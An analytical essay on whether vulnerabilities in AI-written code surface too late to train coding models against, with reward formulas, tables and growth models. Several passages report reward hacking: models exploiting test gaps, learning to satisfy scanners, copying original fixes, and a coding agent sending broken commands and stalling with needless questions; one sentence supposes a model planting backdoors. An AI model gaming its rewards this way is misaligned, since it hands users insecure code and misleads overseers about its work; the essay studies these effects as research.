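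This stage makes a model likely to write code that is common in its training data, whether or not that code is safe. Latent vulnerabilities in the data are not labeled. In TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, an executive at the security company Veracode blames public code for the flat results in security tests like his company's. Public code includes, for example, WebGoat, a deliberately insecure Java program for teaching security. His explanation is plausible, but he is guessing about what AI companies train on. His own figures suggest that later stages of training matter too. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models wrote secure code in at least 70% of the tests and the non-reasoning GPT-5-chat in 52%, though both presumably learned from much the same public code.

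Developers then train the model on selected examples of good work. The Qwen Team, for instance, filtered some answers to coding questions for correctness and security.

In reinforcement learning, the model then tries a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

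Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

For code, the reward is often the share of tests that an attempt passes. Qwen Team built tasks scored this way from pull requests that fixed bugs, and made about 800,000 more by inserting bugs into existing projects. The team kept an inserted bug only if it made the project's existing tests fail. This rule makes the scoring reliable, but it excludes any flaw that the existing tests would miss.

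### Two solutions with the same reward

Suppose the task is to write a function that shows customers their invoices. Here are two solutions and the test that scores them, in ten lines of Python:

```python
def invoice_a(user, number):
    return invoices[number].text

def invoice_b(user, number):
    found = invoices[number]
    if found.owner != user:
        raise PermissionError("not your invoice")
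    return found.text

def test(invoice):
    assert invoice("ann", 17) == "Ann owes 40 euros"
    assert invoice("bob", 18) == "Bob owes 25 euros"
```

Invoice 17 belongs to Ann and invoice 18 to Bob. Both solutions pass both checks and earn the full reward of 1. But invoice_a never checks which user made the request, so Ann can read Bob's invoice by requesting number 18. A security scanner would find no dangerous command to match here, although a style checker might flag that the function never uses the user's name.

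If the model makes four attempts and writes each version twice, all four rewards are 1. Every reward equals the mean, so training on this task favours neither version. A third check could test that Ann's request for invoice 18 raises a PermissionError. The flawed version would then pass two of the three checks and the safe one all three. The mean reward would be 0.83, and A would be −1 for the flawed attempts and +1 for the safe ones. The model would learn to check the owner, but only because somebody thought of the attack and wrote a test for it.

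Weak tests are a known problem in reinforcement learning for code, even apart from security. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that earn full credit without solving the task, by exploiting gaps in the tests or faults in the software that runs them. Patching these loopholes during training reduced such cheating from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new tasks that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. A missing owner check may be harder to catch than cheating, because invoice_a does what the task asked.

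### The signals in order of delay

| Signal | Delay after writing | What it can detect | Known use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation and tests | seconds to minutes | code that doesn't run or fails a tested case | common reward, for example in Qwen's tasks |
| Static analysis | seconds to minutes | flaws with a known pattern | research models |
| Attack tests | minutes | flaws that somebody thought to attack | research models |
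| Human review | hours to days | anything the reviewer notices, including poor design | code reviews in Qwen's data |
| Reverts and follow-up fixes | days to weeks | faults that show up in use | past bug fixes in Qwen's data |
| Vulnerability reports | months to years | security flaws that somebody found | research models and models for security work |

Static analysis is the earliest of these signals that can address security directly. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) rates static checking as a reward that takes few resources, since it requires neither a reference solution nor running the code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds security scanners much less suitable. Each training step produces thousands of attempts, too many for a thorough scanner such as CodeQL.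 Many scanners also need code that compiles, while a training task may ask for only a single function. The two assessments probably differ because a light checker does far less analysis than CodeQL.

Human judgement can reach a model faster than the table suggests if its developers train it on what users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept the edits it suggests. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into rewards and produces a new version every five hours.

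Surikov writes that AI-written code may repeat the same flaws indefinitely because no feedback loop improves the models. Cursor's practice shows that this is too strong as a general claim, but accepting a suggestion is a much weaker check than reviewing it. A programmer who accepts invoice_a, sees the right invoice and moves on has given a positive signal for the flawed version.

Training a coding agent on users' reactions made its edits last 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%, according to daily.dev's summary of the Composer post. The agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by sending broken commands to its tools, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

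Updating a model more often does not reveal slow-to-surface flaws any sooner, though. If flaws follow the 1,501-day curve, people find and fix only about one in 7,200 within five hours.

### What comes to light between releases

The share of flaws that people find and fix in a given time depends heavily on the project. These are the shares on exponential curves with three of the mean lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured:

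| Time since writing | Chromium (mean 758 days) | All projects (1,501 days) | OpenSSL (2,602 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 90 days | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 180 days | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| 1 year | 38% | 22% | 13% |
| 2 years | 62% | 39% | 24% |

These figures are based on the assumption that flaws in agents' code behave like the flaws people wrote in C and C++ projects before AI tools began searching for flaws on a large scale. AI searches could make the shares much higher. The shares could also be lower, because the sample leaves out flaws that had not yet been found (right truncation).

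Most AI companies release a new model every few months, according to Cursor's undated post on Tab. But a model's training data end some time before its release. Qwen3-Coder-Next's data ended about five months before its technical report came out in March 2026.

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, each with data that end five months before release. For flaws that the first model writes on its release day, this is how many people will have fixed in time for each successor, on the 1,501-day curve:

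| Successor's release | Time for flaws to come to light | Share fixed by then |
|---|---|---|
| after 6 months | 1 month | 2% |
| after 12 months | 7 months | 13% |
| after 18 months | 13 months | 23% |

Flaws that the first model writes later have even less time. But the five-month gap applies to the text used in the prediction stage. Developers can add reinforcement learning tasks later, so evidence of a flaw could reach a successor sooner than the table implies.

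Companies also retire models, meaning they stop offering them to users. If a model writes code at a steady rate for a year and its developer then retires it, people will have fixed about 11% of the flaws in that code by then. The share would be 6% for a model retired after six months and 21% for one retired after two years. Retirement matters less for a model with public weights, such as Qwen3-Coder-Next, because users can keep running their copies indefinitely and its developers cannot change those copies.

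### Three meanings of correction

Suppose somebody finds the flaw in invoice_a three years after a model wrote it. "Correcting" it can mean three different things.

- **Repairing the code.** A developer adds the owner check, which protects that program's customers. The repair does not change any model, and it leaves the same mistake in place wherever else the model made it.
- **Changing the model that wrote it.** The model's developers train it further so that it checks ownership from now on. They can do this only while they still maintain the model. Cursor's frequent updates to Composer are an example, although one could also call each new version a successor.
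- **Changing its successors.** Developers use the flaw as a test or a training example for a later model. This affects only code that the later model writes.

After a model is retired, developers can still repair the code it wrote, but they can usefully change only its successors. How well that works depends partly on what the successors have already learned from the retired model. Qwen Team used an earlier model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to produce example sessions for training Qwen3-Coder-Next. The team removed sessions that failed the task, ended improperly or contained malformed commands, but these filters would keep a session that produced invoice_a. A flawed coding pattern could therefore pass to a successor before anyone knows about it.

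### Rewarding security directly

Researchers have tried to avoid the long wait by adding a security score to the reward. In the simplest version, the score comes from a scanner. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) weights tests at 0.6 and the results of Bandit, a scanner for Python, at 0.4. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit found no problems in any of the programs, so they all received the same security score. With GRPO, a score that is the same for every attempt cancels out and has no effect on training.

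Wu, Du and colleagues replaced the scanner with an AI model they had trained to recognise vulnerabilities. They also used known flaws to generate 24,000 coding tasks, covering 24 CWE categories, that invite the same mistakes. For each task, the model checks only for the type of flaw the task is meant to provoke.

A model trained only to avoid flaws could write nothing, since an empty program has no flaws. Wu, Du and colleagues therefore compare each attempt with the code that the model wrote before this training. An attempt gets 1 point for correct formatting, 2 if the judge finds no flaw, and between −2 and 1 for its length. If the judge finds the code secure, a further term multiplies the security and length scores and grows with the code's structural similarity to the original. An empty program scores −3, insecure code of the original length scores 2, and secure code with nearly the original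 structure scores close to 8.

They measured the result with an "effective safety rate", which counts secure programs in proportion to how well they work:

| Model | Before training | Two earlier methods | Wu, Du and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 11.6% and 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 13.1% and 19.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.5% and 20.2% | 35.8% |

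The earlier methods often made code look safer but broke so much of it that the overall result got worse. They reduced Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's functionality score from 57% to between 37% and 40%, while the new method reduced it by about one point. The new method's gain of "approximately 10%" is relative and amounts to 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. The figures average two benchmarks, one of which used an AI model to judge whether the code worked. On the other, which used actual tests, the two Qwen models gained 3.9 and 1.4 points, and CodeLlama lost 0.9 points.

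The judge also makes many mistakes. On four sets of labelled examples, it caught 81% of the vulnerable code on average, but only 59% of its alarms were correct. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, adds that learned judges can drift as the models they score change, whereas scores from ordinary software tools do not depend on a model.

### When a model learns to satisfy the scanner

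A reward with random errors slows learning, but a reward with consistent errors is worse because the model can learn to exploit them. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, found that CodeQL passed 82% of the secure cases in one benchmark, but also 66% of the insecure ones. If the reward were 1 for passing CodeQL and 0 for failing, secure code would receive only 0.16 more on average than insecure code. A model could also increase its reward without writing safer code, by replacing flaws CodeQL detects with flaws it misses.

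Le and colleagues instead attack the code. One AI model writes small scripts that call the new program with hostile input, and the system runs them and records what happens. It discards scripts that carry out the forbidden action themselves, since these would make a sound program look vulnerable. It then uses fixed rules to check the record for signs of a successful attack. During training, it deducts reward only when it finds one.

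They trained two small models with different security rewards, always giving half the weight to ordinary tests. The table shows how much of the models' code both worked and was secure in separate tests that they had not trained on:

| Security reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 39% | 57% |
| Learned judge | 29% | 55% |
| Static analysis and learned judge | 38% | 57% |
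| Attack scripts | 49% | 69% |
| Attack scripts and one of the other two | 52% to 57% | 71% to 77% |

Every model scored higher on its own reward as training went on. But the smaller model's results on separate tests eventually fell while its scores from the static analyser or the learned judge were still rising. This is what we would expect if the model was learning to raise its score rather than to write secure code. Combining the analyser and the learned judge did not solve the problem, but adding attack scripts to either one helped considerably.

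This is good evidence that running the code gives a better signal than only reading it, though Le and colleagues were testing their own method on small models. The benefit may also be smaller in real projects. When they used the attack scripts to help models revise their code without further training, GPT-5.4-mini's score on short tasks rose from 61% to 87%. On changes to whole repositories, the share of its solutions that passed the security tests rose only from 12% to 17%.

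An attack script can find only the flaws its author, human or AI, thinks to test for, so passing every test gives an upper bound on a program's security, as Sun and colleagues note.

Giving a model scanner warnings as advice can also lead it to break working code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), models tended to follow a warning even when the task required the behaviour it flagged, which broke the program. Telling the models to put the task first did not prevent this. On one benchmark, the scanners flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs.

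### Training tasks from old vulnerabilities

If developers can train a new model on vulnerabilities that people have already fixed, they don't have to wait for similar flaws in the model's own code to be discovered. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned past vulnerability fixes into 679 tasks from 344 projects, covering 177 CWE categories. As in the benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities, the model has to rewrite code that once contained a flaw. AI-generated tests then check whether known kinds of attack work on the new code.

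Tests from the original fixes were too narrow for training. They rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, compared with 2.8% for the new tests, while both sets caught more than 98% of the vulnerable ones. The old tests rejected secure solutions mainly because they often required a detail of the original repair. The third check in the invoice example has the same fault. It requires a PermissionError, so it would reject a safe function that returns an empty page when Ann requests Bob's invoice.

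Wang and colleagues had a larger model attempt the tasks, then trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on the solutions that were both working and secure. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Training | Python (186 tasks): working | Working and secure | JavaScript and TypeScript (82 tasks): working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
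| With tests from the original fixes | 41 | 9 | 27 | 5 |
| With the new tests | 52 | 11 | 30 | 7 |

The model wrote far more working code after training, which also explains much of the gain in security. In Python, one sixth of the working solutions were secure before training. At that rate, the 52 working solutions after training would have included about nine secure ones, so about five of the seven additional secure solutions came from the model getting more code to work. The advantage of the new tests is only two tasks in each set, and may come from having 679 training tasks instead of 347.

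As in those benchmarks, agents can cheat by copying the original fix, and they did so in 16% of the 5,174 runs in which Wang and colleagues left the project history available. Rewarding such runs would train the model to search for answers rather than write secure code. Hiding only the relevant commits did not stop the copying, so the researchers removed the entire history and blocked internet access.

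*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the step from a CVE record to a training task. AI agents collect the technical details, rebuild the vulnerable program, write tests and check that a fix works. This takes 48 minutes per vulnerability on average, compared with 5 to 24 hours for an expert. Of 454 CVEs published between May and December 2025, 66.2% produced tasks that passed a manual check. Converting a public vulnerability into training material therefore adds little to the delay.

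Training on more than 1,000 of these tasks raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on a separate set from 5.3% to 35.8%. But the tasks involve repairing a known flaw after a user has reported a problem, which is a different skill from avoiding the flaw while writing new code. The model also improved from 12.5% to 31.3% on a general test of command-line work, so some of the gain probably comes from greater skill with the tools.

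A larger effort, *Feyospace-v1* (2026), started from 343,214 CVE records and produced 69,854 environments that a computer can build and run, to train security-specialised models. It also searched 428,000 Linux kernel commits, classified 38,519 as security-relevant fixes, and turned 12,993 of those into verified environments. The kernel search could supply examples of flaws that were fixed but never given a CVE number. Only about one in five CVE records became a usable environment. Flaws in proprietary programs or special hardware are difficult to rebuild, so such tasks probably teach models more about open-source software than about the private business systems that agents also work on.

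## The argument that flaws surface too late for training

The worry that flaws in agents' code come to light too late for training rests on five premises:

1. Coding agents put vulnerabilities into software that people use.
2. Tests and reviews before release miss a substantial part of them.
3. The missed flaws stay hidden for years.
4. Developers can train a model to avoid these flaws only after somebody finds them.
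5. Meanwhile, agents write much more code, with similar flaws in many projects.

The conclusion is that a growing stock of flaws builds up before training can respond.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction from points that different authors have made. Sun and colleagues warn that code bases can become less secure as agents write more of the code and people review less of it. Hanqing Zhao, the founder of the Vibe Security Radar, told Infosecurity Magazine that teams won't catch everything in review when a machine has written half the code. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a vulnerability that comes from an author's coding habit exists wherever that author wrote code, and that a few AI systems may come to write much of the world's software. The closest statement about training is Surikov's remark about the lack of a feedback loop.

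### Whether agents add flaws on balance

Tests and traced CVEs leave little doubt that agents put some vulnerabilities into released software, but agents may remove more than they add. *AI Code in the Wild* attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people. In every language it covers, AI accounted for a larger share of the fixes than of the vulnerabilities introduced.

The delay between writing a flaw and fixing it makes AI look better in this comparison. Suppose AI's share of all commits rises from zero to 30% over three years, its code is exactly as flawed as people's, and every flaw lasts three years. At the end of that time, AI tools write 30% of the fixes, but people wrote all the flaws being fixed, so AI would look purely beneficial in the data.

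The argument also doesn't require agents to write less secure code than people do. Kraishan found fewer recognisable security smells in agents' pull requests than in human ones. If agents' code is safer overall, it has fewer hidden flaws than human-written code would, but developers still learn of those flaws late.

### What checks before release miss

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. They conclude that code review has become a bottleneck. Overloaded reviewers may well miss more flaws, but they are also catching something when they ask for more revisions, so these measures don't show how many flaws get through.

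AI can also review code, so the amount of review can grow with the amount of code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before engineers merge them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in a retrospective analysis, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's earlier checks had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement. But if the amount of code doubles every year, catching a third of the missed flaws offsets only about seven months of growth. The analysis also looked at bugs that had caused visible problems, which latent vulnerabilities usually don't.

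A reviewing model may also miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes a similar risk for security services. If a few AI systems do most of the defending, one weakness in their methods could expose many targets at once. Sun and colleagues' agents could spot most of the flaws they had copied, so automated review is worth having. But it is unlikely to catch everything, and it may miss the same kinds of flaws in different projects.

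### How long the missed flaws stay hidden

Most measurements showing that bugs last several years predate large-scale searches by AI tools. If those tools find new flaws within months, most of the argument fails. This is probably the argument's weakest point for well-known open-source software, which researchers and companies now scan.

Flaws in private code are harder for outsiders to find. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) describes a future in which people have an AI write small programs for their own use. Attackers usually can't get such a program's code, which makes an attack less likely. But independent researchers can't read it either, and much of the recent success in finding old flaws comes from searching code that anyone can download. The essay predicts that AI tools will soon find flaws in commercial products without the source code. Those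 tools would not help with a program that never leaves its owner's network.

According to the essay, AI tools are also likely to remove the obvious flaws first and leave the subtle ones. The average lifetime of a flaw could then fall sharply while a minority stayed hidden as long as before.

### Whether training has to wait

Most of the flaws that testers find in agents' code belong to types that people have known for years. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports the same vulnerabilities across different models and names their training data as the most plausible origin. If a model learned a mistake from human code, people made that mistake first, and developers can look today for examples that have since been fixed. Researchers have already turned thousands of old vulnerabilities into training tasks. As Schneier on Security points out, AI tools that find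 vulnerabilities also make it easier to train a model to write secure code. Developers can therefore train a model to avoid known types of flaws before anyone reports one in that model's code.

Veracode's test results suggest that late discovery isn't the main obstacle to training models to avoid these types of flaw. Examples of cross-site scripting have been public for decades, yet models still usually fail to prevent it. Model developers may have made little use of those examples in training, or may have cared more about whether the code worked. Either way, finding flaws in deployed code faster would help little.

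New types of flaw and flaws specific to one system are harder to address in advance through training, because there are no old examples of them. They are different problems, however.

The missing owner check in invoice_a is an old type of flaw, but the rule that customers may see only their own invoices is specific to this program. In a small company's shared accounts, every user may be allowed to see every invoice. Finding the flaw would therefore tell a model's developers little about the next program's rules, whether they found it after three days or three years. The useful lesson for the model is to check who may see a record, which it can learn from old examples.

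The argument applies much better to new types of flaw. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, ask whether AI systems write more bugs than people, fewer, or entirely new kinds, and say that experts don't know. For example, agents might routinely write services that trust any request labelled as coming from another agent. Old human-written code would contain hardly any examples of this flaw, scanners would have no rule for it, and nobody would have written an attack test. Training against it would have to wait until somebody found it in use. Testers have so far reported mostly familiar types of flaw, but those are also mostly what they look for, so nobody knows how many flaws are of new types.

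### How much code agents write

Several companies have announced what share of their code AI writes. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives Google's figures as 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Google's engineers review this code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, Thubron collects claims from other firms and warns that they are not always comparable, because some count new code and others count shipped code or any AI-assisted work.

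| Company | Share written by AI | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | more than 80% (May 2026) | lines merged into its code base |
| Google | 75% (April 2026) | new code |
| Snap | more than 65% | new code |
| Microsoft | 20% to 30% | code in its repositories and some projects |

Even within one company, the figure depends on the definition. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said "90%-plus". Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only production code it can attribute to Claude. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason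 to prefer the higher numbers.

The amount of code AI writes matters more than its share of all code. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, Claude's part alone was more than six times what the typical engineer merged per day in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the number of lines overstates the gain in productivity, but lines that add little productivity can still contain vulnerabilities. GitHub had about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. Those commits vary widely in size, and many may never be part of software that anyone uses.

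Google's figures suggest slower growth. If its total output of code had stayed the same, a rise from 25% to 75% in 18 months would mean that its AI-written code doubled about every 11 months. The share can't keep rising at that rate, because from 75% it can grow by only a third. Any further doubling would require Google to write more code overall.

### The same flaw in many programs

More code brings more flaws, and models also tend to repeat the same ones. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write 1,050 programs, mostly web applications such as shops, blogs and social networks. For each model, they made a table linking features that any visitor can see, such as a login form or a file upload, to the flaws that two scanners found in the code behind them. They used the table to predict the flaws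 in new applications by the same model, based only on the visible features.

The table correctly predicted at least one type of flaw in 69% of the new applications with one scanner and 73% with the other, compared with 10% and 20% for the same number of random guesses. It still did better than random guessing when the researchers ignored the most common types of flaw. It also worked on kinds of application that they had left out when building it, so the models seem to tend to produce similar flaws in different kinds of program.

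Different models share some of these habits. When Kordonsky and colleagues used another model's table, it still covered about three quarters as many of the flaws as the matching one. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models given identical prompts also made the same mistakes in the same places. For example, all of their email programs had a template injection flaw, in which outside text can act as instructions to the program that fills in the message. Switching to another company's model may therefore help less than one would hope.

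Models are still far from repeating every flaw. When Kordonsky and colleagues reworded a task, their scores for flaw persistence ranged from 12% to 36%. They also counted flaws using scanner findings, and a manual check of a sample found that 74% to 82% were genuine insecure patterns. The best evidence that models repeat themselves therefore concerns flaws that developers could already find with a scanner and train against, without waiting for them to surface in use.

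Some of the repetition comes from the project rather than the model. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain the code behind a copied flaw, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the repository. An experiment in *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, found almost no copying. Six models wrote flawed code only 1.0% to 5.5% more often after seeing a vulnerable example than after seeing a patched one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results may differ because the models in that experiment received an example with the prompt, while Sun and colleagues' agents worked in real projects where they had to rely on the surrounding code.

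Schneier on Security predicts that custom-written programs will make the world's code more diverse, which would help defenders because a single attack would work in fewer places. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that users could tell a model to vary its methods. It also notes that software already relies heavily on shared code, so flaws that appear in many places at once are not new. If Kordonsky and colleagues are right, though, custom programs written by the same model are less diverse than they look.

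### One find among many copies

When a model repeats a flaw more often, the flaw does more damage, but somebody should also find the first copy sooner. If flaws have a mean lifetime of 1,501 days and people find each copy independently, the average wait for the first find is 1,501 days divided by the number of copies, or about 150 days for ten copies and 1.5 days for a thousand.

These waits are too short, because the first find usually looks like an ordinary mistake in one program. Somebody has to notice that a model wrote the code, suspect that it makes the mistake habitually, and tell its developers. If this happens with one find in a hundred, the average wait for a thousand copies is again about 150 days. The copies may also not be independent, since they could all be in private code that outsiders can't search, or all be hard to spot for the same reason.

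The argument is therefore weak for widespread flaws that are easy to find, and for one-off flaws that would teach a model little even if they were found early. It is strongest for a mistake that a model repeats in many programs and that everyone searching for bugs overlooks.

### How fast a hidden stock grows

A simple model shows how growth and discovery combine. Let I be the number of flaws that agents currently introduce per year, g the rate at which this number grows, and d the discovery rate. Developers fix flaws as soon as people find them, and H is the number still hidden. People find dH flaws a year. In the long run, the hidden stock grows at the same rate as the introductions, so it increases by gH a year. This increase must equal the flaws introduced minus the flaws found:

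gH = I − dH, so H = I / (g + d)

People therefore find d / (g + d) times as many flaws in a year as agents introduce. Because this ratio is the same every year, it is also the share of all flaws introduced so far that people have found:

found share = d / (g + d)

If the number of flaws introduced doubles every year, the growth rate g is ln 2, or 0.693. A mean lifetime of 4.1 years gives a discovery rate d of 1/4.1, or 0.244. The share of flaws found is then d / (d + g), or 0.244 / 0.937, which is about 26%. If better tools cut the mean lifetime to six months, d rises to 2 and the share found rises to about 74%.

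| New flaws double every | Found share, mean lifetime 4.1 years | Found share, mean lifetime 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| two years | 41% | 85% |
| year | 26% | 74% |
| six months | 15% | 59% |

These are long-run values. If agents had started only two years ago, with yearly doubling since then, the shares would be 17% and 66%.

The shares are low partly because the flaws are so new. With yearly doubling, half of all the flaws ever introduced are less than a year old, so people have had little time to look for them. The number of known flaws also doubles every year, even when their share stays at 26%. If agents are introducing 1,000 flaws a year, people are finding about 260 a year, and one year later they are finding about 520 a year. For training, the number of known flaws may matter more than the share, because developers need examples of each habit rather than a complete list of the flaws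 it causes.

Faster discovery helps users less than the jump from 26% to 74% suggests. It reduces the hidden stock from about 1.07 years' worth of new flaws to 0.37, about a third of its former size. If the stock then doubles every year, it returns to its old size in a year and a half. It will keep growing unless new code has fewer flaws per line or the amount of code grows more slowly.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the hidden flaws in a company's systems with a similar equation, but to study whether the company can repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. In his model too, better search tools cause an initial surge of reports, and afterwards the rate of reports depends on how fast new flaws arrive. His results come from theory and simulation, not measurements of real companies.

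The model's biggest simplification is that it uses one discovery rate for every flaw. Suppose that half of the flaws last six months on average and the other half 20 years. People will have found 74% of the short-lived flaws but only 7% of the long-lived ones, or about 40% overall.

There may also be too many flaws for finding some of them to matter much. Aitel and Geer ask whether bugs are sparse or dense, because removing one bug makes a difference if there are six but not if there are 6,000. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites an argument by Spring and Illari, based on computability theory, that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited. Training could still help, because if a single habit caused all 6,000 bugs, finding one of them might be enough to prevent the next 6,000.

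Growth also makes each year of delay more expensive than the one before. Imagine a new habit that starts out producing 100 flaws a year and continues until a corrected model takes over:

| Delay before correction | Flaws written, constant output | Flaws written, output doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 | 60 |
| 1 year | 100 | 144 |
| 2 years | 200 | 433 |
| 4.1 years | 410 | 2,330 |

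If output stays constant, taking 4.1 years to find a new habit leads to about eight times as many flaws as taking six months. If output doubles every year, it leads to 39 times as many. This is the strongest form of the argument for finding new habits early, and it applies even if later training can remove them completely.

### Code that is soon replaced

A flaw does no harm if somebody deletes the code before anyone attacks it. Schneier on Security describes a scenario in which people ask an AI for a program, use it once and throw it away. If all AI-written code were used this way, the long lifetimes of bugs would hardly matter.

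To include replacement in the model, let c be the rate at which hidden flaws disappear along with their code. The found share becomes d / (g + d + c). If code lasts one year on average, c is 1. With yearly doubling and a mean time to discovery of 4.1 years, people have found about 13% of the flaws, 52% have disappeared with the code, and just over a third are still hidden.

Users are better off than before, when 74% of the flaws were hidden. But the share of flaws that are found has halved, so training gets even less evidence from the field. A model's bad coding habit could go unnoticed for years in throwaway programs, then become dangerous when the model writes software that lasts. Schneier on Security predicts that much of this "instant" software will stay on networks for a long time anyway.

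A model that planted flaws on purpose would be another extreme case. A good backdoor can look just like an ordinary programming mistake, as GitHub notes about human attackers, and the pattern would show up late in records of discovered flaws.

### What a quiet period is worth

Developers often improve AI systems by releasing them, watching for failures and correcting the ones they see. This works well for crashes, which users report within days, but it can give a false impression of progress when flaws are slow to surface.

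Suppose an agent writes 200 flaws on the day of its release. Half are obvious defects that last 30 days on average, and half are vulnerabilities that last 1,501 days on average. People report about 65 of the flaws in the first month and two in the seventh. Reports have fallen by 97%, but 87 of the 200 flaws are still there, nearly all of them vulnerabilities. Developers who judged the agent by the number of reports would think almost all of its flaws had been found.

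No reports at all can be weak evidence too. If an agent has written N flaws with a mean lifetime of m days, and people find them independently, the chance that nobody has found any after T days is

e^(−NT/m)

For ten serious flaws, this gives:

| Time since release | Chance of no finds, mean lifetime 1,501 days | Chance of no finds, mean lifetime 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 55% | 0.7% |
| 180 days | 30% | 0.005% |
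| 1 year | 9% | practically zero |

Suppose a company initially thinks it equally likely that its agent has written ten such flaws or none. If flaws last 1,501 days on average, 90 days without finding one should raise the probability of none from 50% to only 65%. If the average is six months, the probability should rise to more than 99%. How much the company should infer from finding no flaws therefore depends on the discovery rate, which nobody knows for new kinds of flaw.

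A deliberate search can provide better evidence than waiting. If an audit had only a 30% chance of finding each of the ten flaws, and those chances were independent, it would miss all ten less than 3% of the time. But if all ten flaws are instances of the same habit, the auditors may recognise either all of them or none, in which case the chance of finding none is 70%.
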